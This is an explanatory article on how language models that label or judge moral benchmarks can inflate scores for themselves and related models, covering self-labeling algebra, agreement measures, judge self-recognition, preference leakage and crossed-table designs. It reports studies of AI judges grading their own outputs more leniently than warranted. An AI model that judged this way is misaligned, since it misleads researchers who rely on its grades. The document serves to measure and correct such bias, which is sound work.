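# Self-preference and model-family advantage when language models label moral benchmarks

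## How a language model becomes the answer key of a moral benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, each with a recorded answer, or label. Researchers put the questions to a model, compare its answers with the labels, and report the share that match. People used to supply the labels. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe the traditional routine as collecting a dataset for one task, having people annotate the correct answers, running the models, and computing a metric.

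Moral benchmarks apply this routine to questions about what someone should do, or which values a choice expresses. Language models now do much of the work of building these benchmarks. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten value benchmarks, including itself, and lists nine as made jointly by people and AI. In some of these nine, the model's work includes labeling.

The labeler is the model whose answers serve as the correct labels, and a candidate is a model that researchers score against those labels. If the labeler and the candidate are the same model or closely related, the candidate's score may overstate how good its moral judgment is.

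### One dilemma, from first draft to score

You are a guest at a friend's house. Your friend has put a lot of effort into dinner, and you dislike the dish. Do you eat it anyway, or admit that you don't like it?

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) built *DailyDilemmas*, a dataset of 1,360 everyday quandaries, almost entirely from GPT-4's output. One dilemma started from a short phrase about eating food you don't like, taken from an older collection of social norms. GPT-4 turned the phrase into a background, a complication and a question with two actions. It then wrote a story of about 80 words on how each action might go wrong, listed the people affected, and named a value at stake for each. It linked eating a dish a friend had cooked to the friend's care in cooking it, and refusing the dish to your honesty.

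DailyDilemmas deliberately stops there. Its dilemmas have no right answer, and it only counts which values each candidate's choices favor. To make a benchmark with a score, a builder also has to give each dilemma to a model and ask which action is right. Suppose the model picks eating the dish. The builder records that as the label and gives the same dilemma to the candidates. A candidate that also picks eating gets a point, and one that would tell the friend gets none. A candidate that matches the label on 810 of 1,000 dilemmas scores 81%. It might have earned that score through good moral judgment or through resemblance to the labeler, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

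### Scenario writer, labeler and judge

A model can have several roles in a benchmark, and a phrase like "LLM-generated" leaves the role unclear. The scenario writer writes the situations, and the labeler supplies the correct answers. When candidates reply in free text, a judge grades each reply, and its grade acts as the label.

One model often fills more than one role, but a benchmark's scenarios and labels can come from different sources. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 1,142 scenarios for the MoralChoice survey, each with one action meant to be clearly better. People decided the labels. Three annotators reviewed each scenario, and the researchers kept the 687 where a majority saw a clear preference. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 31,000 situations that people had typed into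 an online demo. GPT-4 attached 218,000 values, rights and duties to these situations and noted, for most of them, whether the consideration supports or opposes the action.

In D2VBench, humans wrote the answer key and language models apply it. Models first wrote 10,000 Chinese-language dilemmas with four possible actions each. Human annotators revised them and wrote roughly 13 scoring points per action. Two judge models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, then read each candidate's free-text reply, matched it to one or more of the actions, and marked the scoring points it covered.

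A scenario writer can skew the subject matter. Fairness came up in 35% of the DailyDilemmas items, more than any other moral foundation, and Chiu and colleagues interpret this as a preference of GPT-4's. But only the labeler or judge assigns scores, so that is the first role to check against the list of candidates when looking for favoritism.

A panel of models can also label a benchmark. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models from several developers rated how acceptable each action was, from 0 to 1, under five moral theories. The researchers merged the ratings into one consensus, using a statistical procedure that gave more weight to the models it estimated to be more reliable. They then measured each model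 against that consensus, so each model's own ratings had helped determine its answer key, though they had less influence than a lone labeler's would.

### What a label records

The friend's-dinner example used a verdict label, which is a label for which action is right or whether an action is acceptable. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 produce verdict labels for the 680 MoralChoice scenarios in which neither action is clearly better. For each scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned as a utilitarian, then as a deontologist (someone who judges by duties), then as a virtue ethicist, and each time picked the action that best fit the framework. An and Du trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on part of the resulting 2,040 labels and scored it on scenarios it had not seen. The score measures how closely Qwen3-4B matches Claude Sonnet 4's reading of the three frameworks.

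A value tag, such as "care" or "honesty" in the dinner dilemma, identifies which value an action expresses but not whether the action is right. Value tags affect results less visibly than verdicts do, because the candidate never sees them. It only picks an action, and the tag determines which value that choice counts as expressing.

Other labels record which norms an action breaks. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems. In one, a monitoring AI finds that a scientist AI is overstating how well a medicine works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, tagged the values, and marked which actions involve deception, privacy violation, power seeking or one of four other risky behaviors. One of the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came from the same developer as the model that wrote and labeled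 the test. MoralChoice also labels the rules an action breaks, but three human annotators chose those labels. For example, throwing a grenade violates "do not kill", "do not cause pain" and "do not disable".

When answers are free text, the label is often a pass or fail on one rubric item, such as whether the response lists the people the decision affects. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 such items for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each from −3 to +3. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, decides whether a response meets each item. The researchers had tested a dozen judges against human graders and reported each judge's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 100 is perfect, for the group of responses it handled worst. GPT-5 scored 77.46 and cost $156.12 to run, while GPT-oss-120b scored 76.29 and cost $1.91. The choice makes sense on price, but it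 means that an OpenAI model grades a field that includes GPT-5. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges tend to favor answers from their own model family.

### Where a model family begins and ends

Here, a model family is a group of models from one developer whose weights, training data or post-training methods have a common origin. Weights are the numbers a model learns. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer tunes a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo belong to the same family, which does not include Claude.

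Other cases are harder, because a model's weights, data and post-training don't always come from the same place. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways two models can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, either by starting from its weights or by training on its outputs. Or they can belong to one family, with a common architecture and heavily overlapping training data. A model can also inherit from another company's model. DeepSeek, for instance, released versions of its R1 model that it made by post-training base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Such a model belongs with Qwen or Llama by its weights but with DeepSeek by its post-training. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of how to identify a model's origins, treats these hybrids as separate groups, which is part of why it has nine developer families but eleven lineage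 groups.

The boundary of a model family also depends on how it is measured. *Spanner* (2026) compares models by weights alone. It includes models made by distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher's outputs. These students were an average distance of 0.478 from the base models they started from and 1.568 from their teachers. The base models were also 1.568 from the teachers, so by this measure the training had brought the students no closer to their teachers, though only four student-teacher pairs allowed the comparison. A weights-based test would therefore miss the tie between a distilled student and its teacher. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares outputs instead. Matching each of 163 models to the model with the most similar output pattern gave the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

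Similarity within model families also varies for moral choices. Chiu and colleagues found that models of different sizes within the GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1, Claude and Qwen 2.5 families ranked values in much the same order on AIRiskDilemmas. Variants within Llama 4 and within Gemma 3 differed a lot on values such as care and freedom. Gemma 3 12B was more like the older Gemma 2 27B, possibly because Google had trained it on the older model's outputs.

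Benchmark builders should therefore record not just each model's developer but also the base weights it started from and any teacher model whose outputs it learned from. The teacher entry will often be blank, since most developers don't disclose their training data.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of items on which candidate and labeler give the same answer. Its weakness is that two models can agree often just because both give one answer most of the time. Suppose a labeler and a candidate each sort 100 actions into acceptable and unacceptable:

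| | Labeler: acceptable | Labeler: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: acceptable | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Candidate: unacceptable | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 items, so raw agreement is 0.84. But each says "acceptable" 80% of the time. If they answered at random with those frequencies, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the items. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the pair fills:

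kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A candidate that calls every action acceptable has a raw agreement of 0.80, only four points lower, but its chance agreement is also 0.80, so its kappa is 0. Giving the same answer every time can also produce high raw agreement on real label sets. In the evaluation part of the MoralReason data, the first of the two listed actions carries the deontological label in 74.7% of scenarios, so a candidate that always chose the first action would match about three-quarters of the labels.

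Researchers also use kappa to report agreement between people. Two experts who graded the same responses for MoReBench reached 0.75. Annotators who rated the value tags in AIRiskDilemmas on a five-point scale reached a weighted kappa of 0.61, which gives partial credit for near misses. Human agreement is a useful baseline for judging agreement between models. If two people reach 0.6 on a set of verdicts and a candidate model reaches 0.9 with the labeler on the same items, resemblance between the two models explains the higher score at least as well as moral skill does.

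Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. If a candidate and a labeler share a tendency from common training, such as favoring honesty whenever it conflicts with kindness, every match that tendency produces counts as genuine agreement.

### Why moral labels are a special case

If a labeler records 17 × 24 as 398 and a candidate from the same family makes the same mistake, the candidate gets a point it shouldn't have. But anyone can do the multiplication, get 408, and correct the key. Mathematics and code mostly allow this kind of check. Moral dilemmas often don't, because they "allow for multiple defensible conclusions", as *MoReBench* puts it. Suppose the labeler's answer is to eat your friend's dish, a candidate from the same family agrees, and an unrelated model's answer is to speak up. No comparable check can show whether the related candidate judged better or only judged the way the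 labeler does.

Some MoralChoice scenarios are as easy as deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian. People agree on those, so their judgment provides an outside check on a model's label. Contested scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie, are harder to check. An and Du chose contested scenarios so that training would have room to change a model's decisions. Their frameworks still allow a partial check, because a philosopher can argue on stated grounds that Claude Sonnet 4 got utilitarianism wrong. A bare label such as "this action is right" gives the philosopher much less to argue with.

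Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that people facing a dilemma "often seek reference, not truth", and they present their scores as alignment with a consensus among models, not as accuracy. That seems the right description, and calling the scores a measure of moral competence would require a further argument.

An answer key written by people is a better reference, but it is still open to dispute. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the expert-written MoReBench rubrics and concluded that 44% of them broke the benchmark's own requirement that items be general enough. Rewriting those items raised the scores of the same model answers by 18.4 points on average.

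Asking a second model to confirm the labels is a limited safeguard, because models from different companies can share a leaning, and a label they agree on may still reflect a narrow view. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that frontier models agreed with one another on the moral grounds for a judgment considerably more than they agreed with people. Scherrer and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in earlier models, where those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed especially strongly on the ambiguous scenarios.

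The most common safeguard is to show people a sample of the model's labels and ask whether they are good. The results usually look reassuring. For example, all three annotators approved 91% of the values, rights and duties that Sorensen and colleagues asked them to check. But approving a label is much easier than arriving at it independently. Most readers would accept "care" as the value behind eating the friend's dish, and probably "gratitude", "politeness" or "respect" too. GPT-4 picked one of these, and annotators who only judge whether a label fits could not detect whether a related model picks the same one more often than an unrelated model would, as it might.

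## Why a model scores higher against its own labels

If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, it will score 100% on a set of 1,000 dilemmas that it labeled itself. It would get the same score if its answers were deeply immoral, or if it had chosen each one by coin toss and remembered the result, because the score measures only the model's consistency.

Most models are less consistent than this. They usually sample their answers, so a model can call an action wrong on one run and acceptable on the next. The probability of each answer then determines how much a model can expect to gain by labeling its own test.

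### The proof that self-labeling helps on average

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, a study of models that write benchmarks, prove that models score at least as high on their own labels as on one another's, on average. Write p_i(y) for the probability that model i gives answer y to some question. Suppose one run of model i supplies the label and a second, independent run takes the test. Both runs give answer y with probability p_i(y)², so the chance that they match on some answer is

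self-agreement of i = sum over y of p_i(y)²

If model j supplies the label instead, the chance of a match is

cross-agreement of i and j = sum over y of p_i(y) × p_j(y)

The proof compares two averages over a group of T models. E1 is the average self-agreement. E2 is the average over all T² pairings of a labeler with a candidate. Subtracting one from the other gives

E1 − E2 = 1/(2T²) × sum over i, j and y of [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

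The squares appear because (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, where a² and b² are terms in the self-agreements and ab is a term in the cross-agreement. Squares can't be negative, so E1 is never smaller than E2, and the two are equal only if all the models have identical probabilities. The proof doesn't use the correct answer, so it holds for moral dilemmas as well as arithmetic.

Suppose a dilemma has two possible answers, "wrong" and "acceptable". Model A answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.3. Two independent answers from A match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and two from B match with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. An answer from A matches one from B with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34.

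| Candidate | Score on A's labels | Score on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Each model ranks first on its own answer key. The average self-agreement is 0.70, 36 points above the cross-agreement of 0.34. The formula in *SILENCER* gives a gap of only 18 points because its E2 term, (0.82 + 0.34 + 0.34 + 0.58) / 4 = 0.52, includes the pairings in which a model is scored against its own labels. Without those pairings, the gap for two models and two answers is the squared difference between the models' probabilities, (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36.

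### Why the result can fail for a single model

Yuan, Li and colleagues sum up their proof by saying that a model's own labels cannot be worse for it than another model's. That is true of the average but not of every model. Suppose A now answers "wrong" with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9:

| Candidate | Score on A's labels | Score on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.82 |

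A scores six points higher on B's labels than on its own. A usually leans only slightly toward one answer, so its own labels are close to random, while B's labels nearly always match the answer A leans toward. B scores 24 points higher on its own labels than on A's, so the average own-label gain across the two models is nine points. B also scores higher than A on both sets of labels, including A's. So if a benchmark builder checks one model and finds no own-label advantage, other models in the comparison may still have a large one.

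Builders can make a labeler less random by running it several times and keeping its most common answer. This removes the advantage in the second example, since both labelers would record "wrong" and A would score 0.6 on either key. But it increases the advantage when the models' most common answers differ. In the first example, A's key would be "wrong" and B's "acceptable", so A would score 0.9 on its own key and 0.1 on B's, while B would score 0.7 on its own and 0.3 on A's. The average gap would grow from 36 points to 60.

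The expected advantage over a whole benchmark is the average over its items. For models that never vary their answers, it equals the share of items on which the two models disagree. A candidate that matches another model's labels on 810 of 1,000 dilemmas would score 19 points higher if the labels were its own.

In mathematics, much of such a gain may be deserved, because the model should get credit for matching a label that is correct. The undeserved part comes from errors the model makes both when it labels the questions and when it is tested on them. Yuan, Li and colleagues split the advantage into parts due to question wording, subject matter and wrong labels, and found that wrong labels contributed the most. On a contested dilemma, a benchmark builder can't identify the wrong labels and so can't subtract their contribution.

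### From one model to its family

The same algebra covers relatives of the labeler. Rearranging it gives

cross-agreement of i and j = average of their two self-agreements − ½ × sum over y of [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

If two candidates are equally decisive, the one with probabilities closer to the labeler's gets the higher score. In the first example, a smaller model from A's family that answers "wrong" with probability 0.85 would score 0.78 on A's labels and 0.36 on B's. It would score 0.42 higher on this item when A is the labeler, even though it had no part in the labeling.

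The formula uses the distances between models but not who built them, so family matters only because models from the same family tend to give similar answers. A family whose members differ as much as the Llama 4 or Gemma 3 variants do would gain little if one of its own models produced the labels. An unrelated model that happened to answer like the labeler would gain as much as a model from the labeler's family.

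### Judges that recognize their own writing

Everything so far applies to a candidate that gives a one-word verdict. A judge that grades free text can also respond to how the text is written. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own answers higher than their quality warrants. One early explanation was that judges recognize their own writing.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in their 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They showed each model two summaries of an article, one its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, 500 examples were enough to raise both above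 90% accuracy. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

Some of GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was deserved. People who compared the summaries chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 favored its own more strongly than they did.

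It's less clear that recognition causes the preference, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't establish this. In one test they told the judges who had written each summary, then swapped the names. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favoring the summary labeled with their own name. On the other collection, and for Llama 2, the swap made no clear difference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites later work by Chae and colleagues in which marking a text as the judge's own shifted the scores. Benchmark builders can prevent that by hiding the names, but a judge might still recognize its own style.

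The judges in these early experiments were also inconsistent. Reversing the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. A judge that is unsure which answer is right can look biased because it will often pick its own wrong answer, but it would pick another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's and checking whether the judge's choices change. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, though some bias remained.

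Some newer judges are still more lenient toward outputs they recognize as their own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether outputs met specific requirements that a program could also check. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, nine open-weight judges had a combined ratio of 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. On instruction-following tasks, the two ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to support much of a conclusion. The coding result could also arise because a judge is more likely to claim code as its own when it already believes the code is correct.

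Not all judges favor their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own answers, nine rated them lower, and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among those that favored their own answers most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. So knowing that a judge is also a candidate doesn't tell you whether its score is too high or too low.

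### Text the judge finds predictable

A judge could also favor its own writing without recognizing it, because it favors text it finds predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next word or word fragment as if it had ten equally likely options. A model tends to give its own writing a low perplexity, since the text is made of words the model was likely to produce.

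*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), an early study of this explanation, used conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. The voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer. Neither answer contained an error, so the disagreement was about style.

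Wataoka and colleagues then sorted pairs of answers by how much they differed in perplexity. Five of six judges clearly favored the answer that was more predictable to them, and four did so more strongly than people did. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, four of the six chose their own text about as often as another model's. This suggests that judges favor their own answers because those answers are predictable to them, and that they would favor another model's answers for the same reason. But the researchers couldn't compute perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the judges they tested.

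Pombal and colleagues later found that predictability doesn't fully explain self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems. It was 1.03 on a set of medical conversations and 0.94 on instruction-following tasks, so little or no bias remained on those. They couldn't make a reliable comparison for less predictable outputs, because few of a judge's own answers fell into that range. Length also mattered on coding problems, where the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because errors in long code are harder to find.

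Text that is predictable to one model may also be predictable to others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* examines data on models choosing between texts and finds a shared preference for model-written text, but no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A preference that all judges share would put human writers at a disadvantage against models, but it would have much less effect on most moral benchmarks, which rank only models.

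### Judges and candidates that make the same mistakes

A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer from another model if it would have given the same answer itself. This can happen whenever the two models make the same mistakes, even if the judge does not recognize whose answer it is and the models write in different styles.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this on 8,707 exam questions. They gave each question to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, using only their own knowledge.

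The similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the sum of products used for cross-agreement in the self-labeling proof, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement, which replaces kappa's chance agreement, is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, and the formula corrects for this. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more than their accuracies imply, and a positive score means they also tend to share errors.

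The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the nine judges. Accurate models might be both more similar to a good judge and more deserving of high scores, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

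This is the judge study most relevant to moral labels, because it measures similarity from choices among fixed options. However, its control for accuracy can't be applied to contested dilemmas, so a builder can calculate how often the candidate and the labeler agree, but not how much of that agreement comes from both being right.

Choosing a labeler from another developer helps only if it answers differently from the models being scored. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. If that also holds for moral judgments, the score gap between candidates related to the labeler and unrelated ones should shrink over time, but the labels won't be any more trustworthy as a result.

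### Candidates trained on the judge's outputs

Developers often train one model on text written by another. If the model that wrote the text, or a related model, later serves as the judge, it may favor the model trained on that text. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

To measure leakage, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other in pairs. A student's leakage is the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers in the pair. For example, if a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and its leakage is 20%, because 60 is 20% higher than 50. The reported score is the mean for the two students.

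With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini, 16.4% for Llama paired with Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o paired with Llama. The last score might mean neither judge favored its own student. But the score only compares two judges with each other, so it would also be near zero if both favored the same kind of answer.

For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, Li and colleagues also replaced the judges with relatives of the teachers. The score was 8.9% with close relatives, such as GPT-4-turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% with more distant ones, such as GPT-3.5-turbo. A judge from the teacher's family therefore showed some of the same favoritism, though this comparison covers only one pair of teachers and one student model. The way the student learned also mattered, since the score was −2.7% when the researchers only put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt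 instead of training the student on them.

Recognition doesn't seem to be the cause here, because the judges did about as well as guessing or worse when asked to identify their own students' answers. A small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. Some of these traces were stylistic. In a later run, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and the Llama and Gemini score from 18.8% to 14.6%. The leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing. It was also larger when the judges reasoned about fairness than when they reasoned about completeness, which is a concern for moral benchmarks.

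In a newer study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect and didn't find it. They were building an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. The judges included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. If the Claude judge favored models trained on Claude's text, its scores for both models should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew.

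That didn't happen on any of the seven measures. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. DeShong and colleagues also checked whether the Qwen and Granite judges favored the student from their own family, and neither judge met the criterion for bias.

The dental study is a weak test of leakage, though. Every student learned entirely from Claude's examples, even at the smallest size, so a constant bias in favor of Claude-trained models would not have shown up, as DeShong and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues varied the share of one teacher's text in a training set of fixed size and found that leakage rose with the share. The dental study also used a successor of the teacher as its judge, had only 200 responses per student at each size, and scored answers one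 at a time. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is considerably stronger when judges compare two answers side by side, as Li and colleagues' judges did. The dental result is therefore compatible with modest leakage, but it suggests that a builder who grades answers separately shouldn't expect an effect of 20% or more.

### Which mechanisms can act on a bare verdict

When a benchmark uses verdict labels, no model reads the candidate's prose, so neither recognition nor predictable phrasing can explain a high score. Hiding the candidates' names or rewriting their answers therefore wouldn't help. The remaining explanation is similarity between the models' answers. The self-labeling proof relies only on this similarity, and Goel and colleagues measured it.

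Preference leakage can occur whether a candidate answers in prose or with bare labels. Style can contribute only in prose, but a candidate trained on the labeler's outputs may also have learned to reach the labeler's verdicts, which would raise its score on bare labels too. For example, An and Du deliberately trained Qwen3-4B on Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. Li and colleagues measured only preferences between free-text answers, so their percentages don't show how much ordinary training on a teacher's text changes a student's moral verdicts.

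Predictable text might still have an indirect effect, because the options in a multiple-choice dilemma are also text. If the labeler also wrote the scenario and described one of the two actions in wording that is more predictable to it, the labeler and related models might favor that option for reasons unrelated to morality. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by having an unrelated model reword the options and seeing whether the answers change.

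All of these mechanisms can affect rubric grades, even a "pass" on one item of a MoReBench rubric, which looks like a bare label, because the judge has to read the candidate's prose to produce the grade.

If the candidate has to name the value itself, value tags behave like verdicts, but there are more cases where two models can differ without either being wrong. In the example of the guest who eats a dish they dislike, suppose the possible tags are "care", "gratitude", "politeness" and "respect", and all four fit. The labeler picks "care" with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A related model with the same probabilities matches the labeler with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. An unrelated model that picks "respect" with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1 matches it with probability 0.16, so the related model scores more than three times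 as high.

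## Measuring the advantage with a crossed table

With a single answer key, a candidate could score well because it has good judgment or because it resembles the labeler. A crossed table scores each candidate's answers against every labeler's key, which shows how the score changes with the labeler.

A crossed table uses a labeler and a candidate from each of at least three model families. Every labeler answers the same dilemmas under the same instructions, and each labeler's answers form a separate key. Each candidate then answers the dilemmas once, and its answers are scored against every key. Three labelers and three candidates take six runs and fill nine cells. A model that is both labeler and candidate needs a separate run for each role, because its stored labels would match themselves perfectly. The table measures own-label advantage when a family's labeler and candidate are the same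 model, and family advantage when they are different models.

In the example below, labelers A, B and C come from the same model families as candidates A′, B′ and C′, respectively. Each cell shows the share of dilemmas on which the candidate matches the labeler.

| | A′ | B′ | C′ | Labeler average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.820 |
| Labeler B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.810 |
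| Labeler C | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.810 |
| Candidate average | 0.857 | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.813 |

### Comparing along a row and down a column

The most obvious comparison is between candidates in the same row. On A's labels, A′ scores 0.90 and the other two candidates average 0.78, a difference of 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.075 for B and −0.03 for C. By this measure, A's family has a large advantage and C's has a slight disadvantage.

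But C′ also scores lowest on the labels from A and B. Its general weakness lowers its score on C's labels too, which hides the advantage it gets from them. A′ scores well on every set of labels and comes a close second on B's, so A's labels look more favorable to it than they are.

Comparing down a column avoids this problem, because the candidate's answers stay the same and only the labels change. A′ scores 0.90 on A's labels and averages 0.835 on the other two sets, a difference of 0.065. The differences for B′ and C′ are 0.045 and 0.055. All three candidates do better on their own family's labels, and B′ gains enough to overtake A′ when B is the labeler.

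When dilemmas have two options, a column comparison depends only on the dilemmas where the labelers disagree. Suppose A and B disagree on 200 of 1,000. On each of those, A′ must match exactly one of them. If it matches A on 130 and B on 70, it agrees with 60 more of A's labels than B's, which is the gap between 0.90 and 0.84. The number of disputed dilemmas also limits how precise the estimate can be. With 200, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 1.4 percentage points. A benchmark of 100 dilemmas with the same rate of disagreement would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, nearly as large as the smallest advantage in the table.

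In one study, the choice of comparison changed whether two judges appeared to favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Win rates alone would suggest no self-preference in two Qwen judges, which placed their own answers above a competitor's only 30.2% and 18.8% of the time. The other judges ranked those same answers even lower, by an average of 0.73 and 0.32 positions.

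### Adjusting for labelers that are easy to match

Column comparisons assume that all labelers are equally easy to match, which is rarely true. Most candidates will often match a labeler that consistently gives the most common answer, while all candidates will match a labeler less often if its answers vary between runs. If A were easier to match and every candidate scored 0.06 higher on its labels, the column differences would become 0.125 for A′, 0.015 for B′ and 0.025 for C′, even though no family's advantage had changed.

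Double-centering removes differences between labelers as well as differences between candidates. For each cell, it computes

interaction = score − labeler average − candidate average + overall average

For labeler C and candidate C′, the interaction is 0.79 − 0.810 − 0.753 + 0.813 = 0.040. The interactions for A and B are 0.037 and 0.033. The interactions are smaller than the column differences partly because each average includes the own-family cell. In a table with three families, multiplying the interactions by 3/2 puts them on the same scale as the column differences.

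| Measure | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row difference | 0.120 | 0.075 | −0.030 | 0.055 |
| Column difference | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Interaction | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Interaction × 3/2 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.055 |

A no longer has the largest advantage, because its labels were slightly easier for models from all three families to match. The average advantage is 0.055 whether it is calculated from the row differences, the column differences or the rescaled interactions. A builder who only wants the average can therefore subtract the mean of the six cross-family cells from the mean of the three own-family cells. The more careful methods matter for deciding which family benefits and by how much.

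In small tables, double-centering shifts part of one family's advantage to the others. If only A had an advantage, of 0.06, the rescaled interactions would be 0.04 for A and 0.01 each for B and C. To avoid this, a builder can use only the cells that pair different families to estimate how easy each labeler is to match and how well each candidate does. Each family's advantage is then its own-family score minus the score those estimates predict. For the example table, this gives 0.055 for A, 0.045 for B and 0.065 for C.

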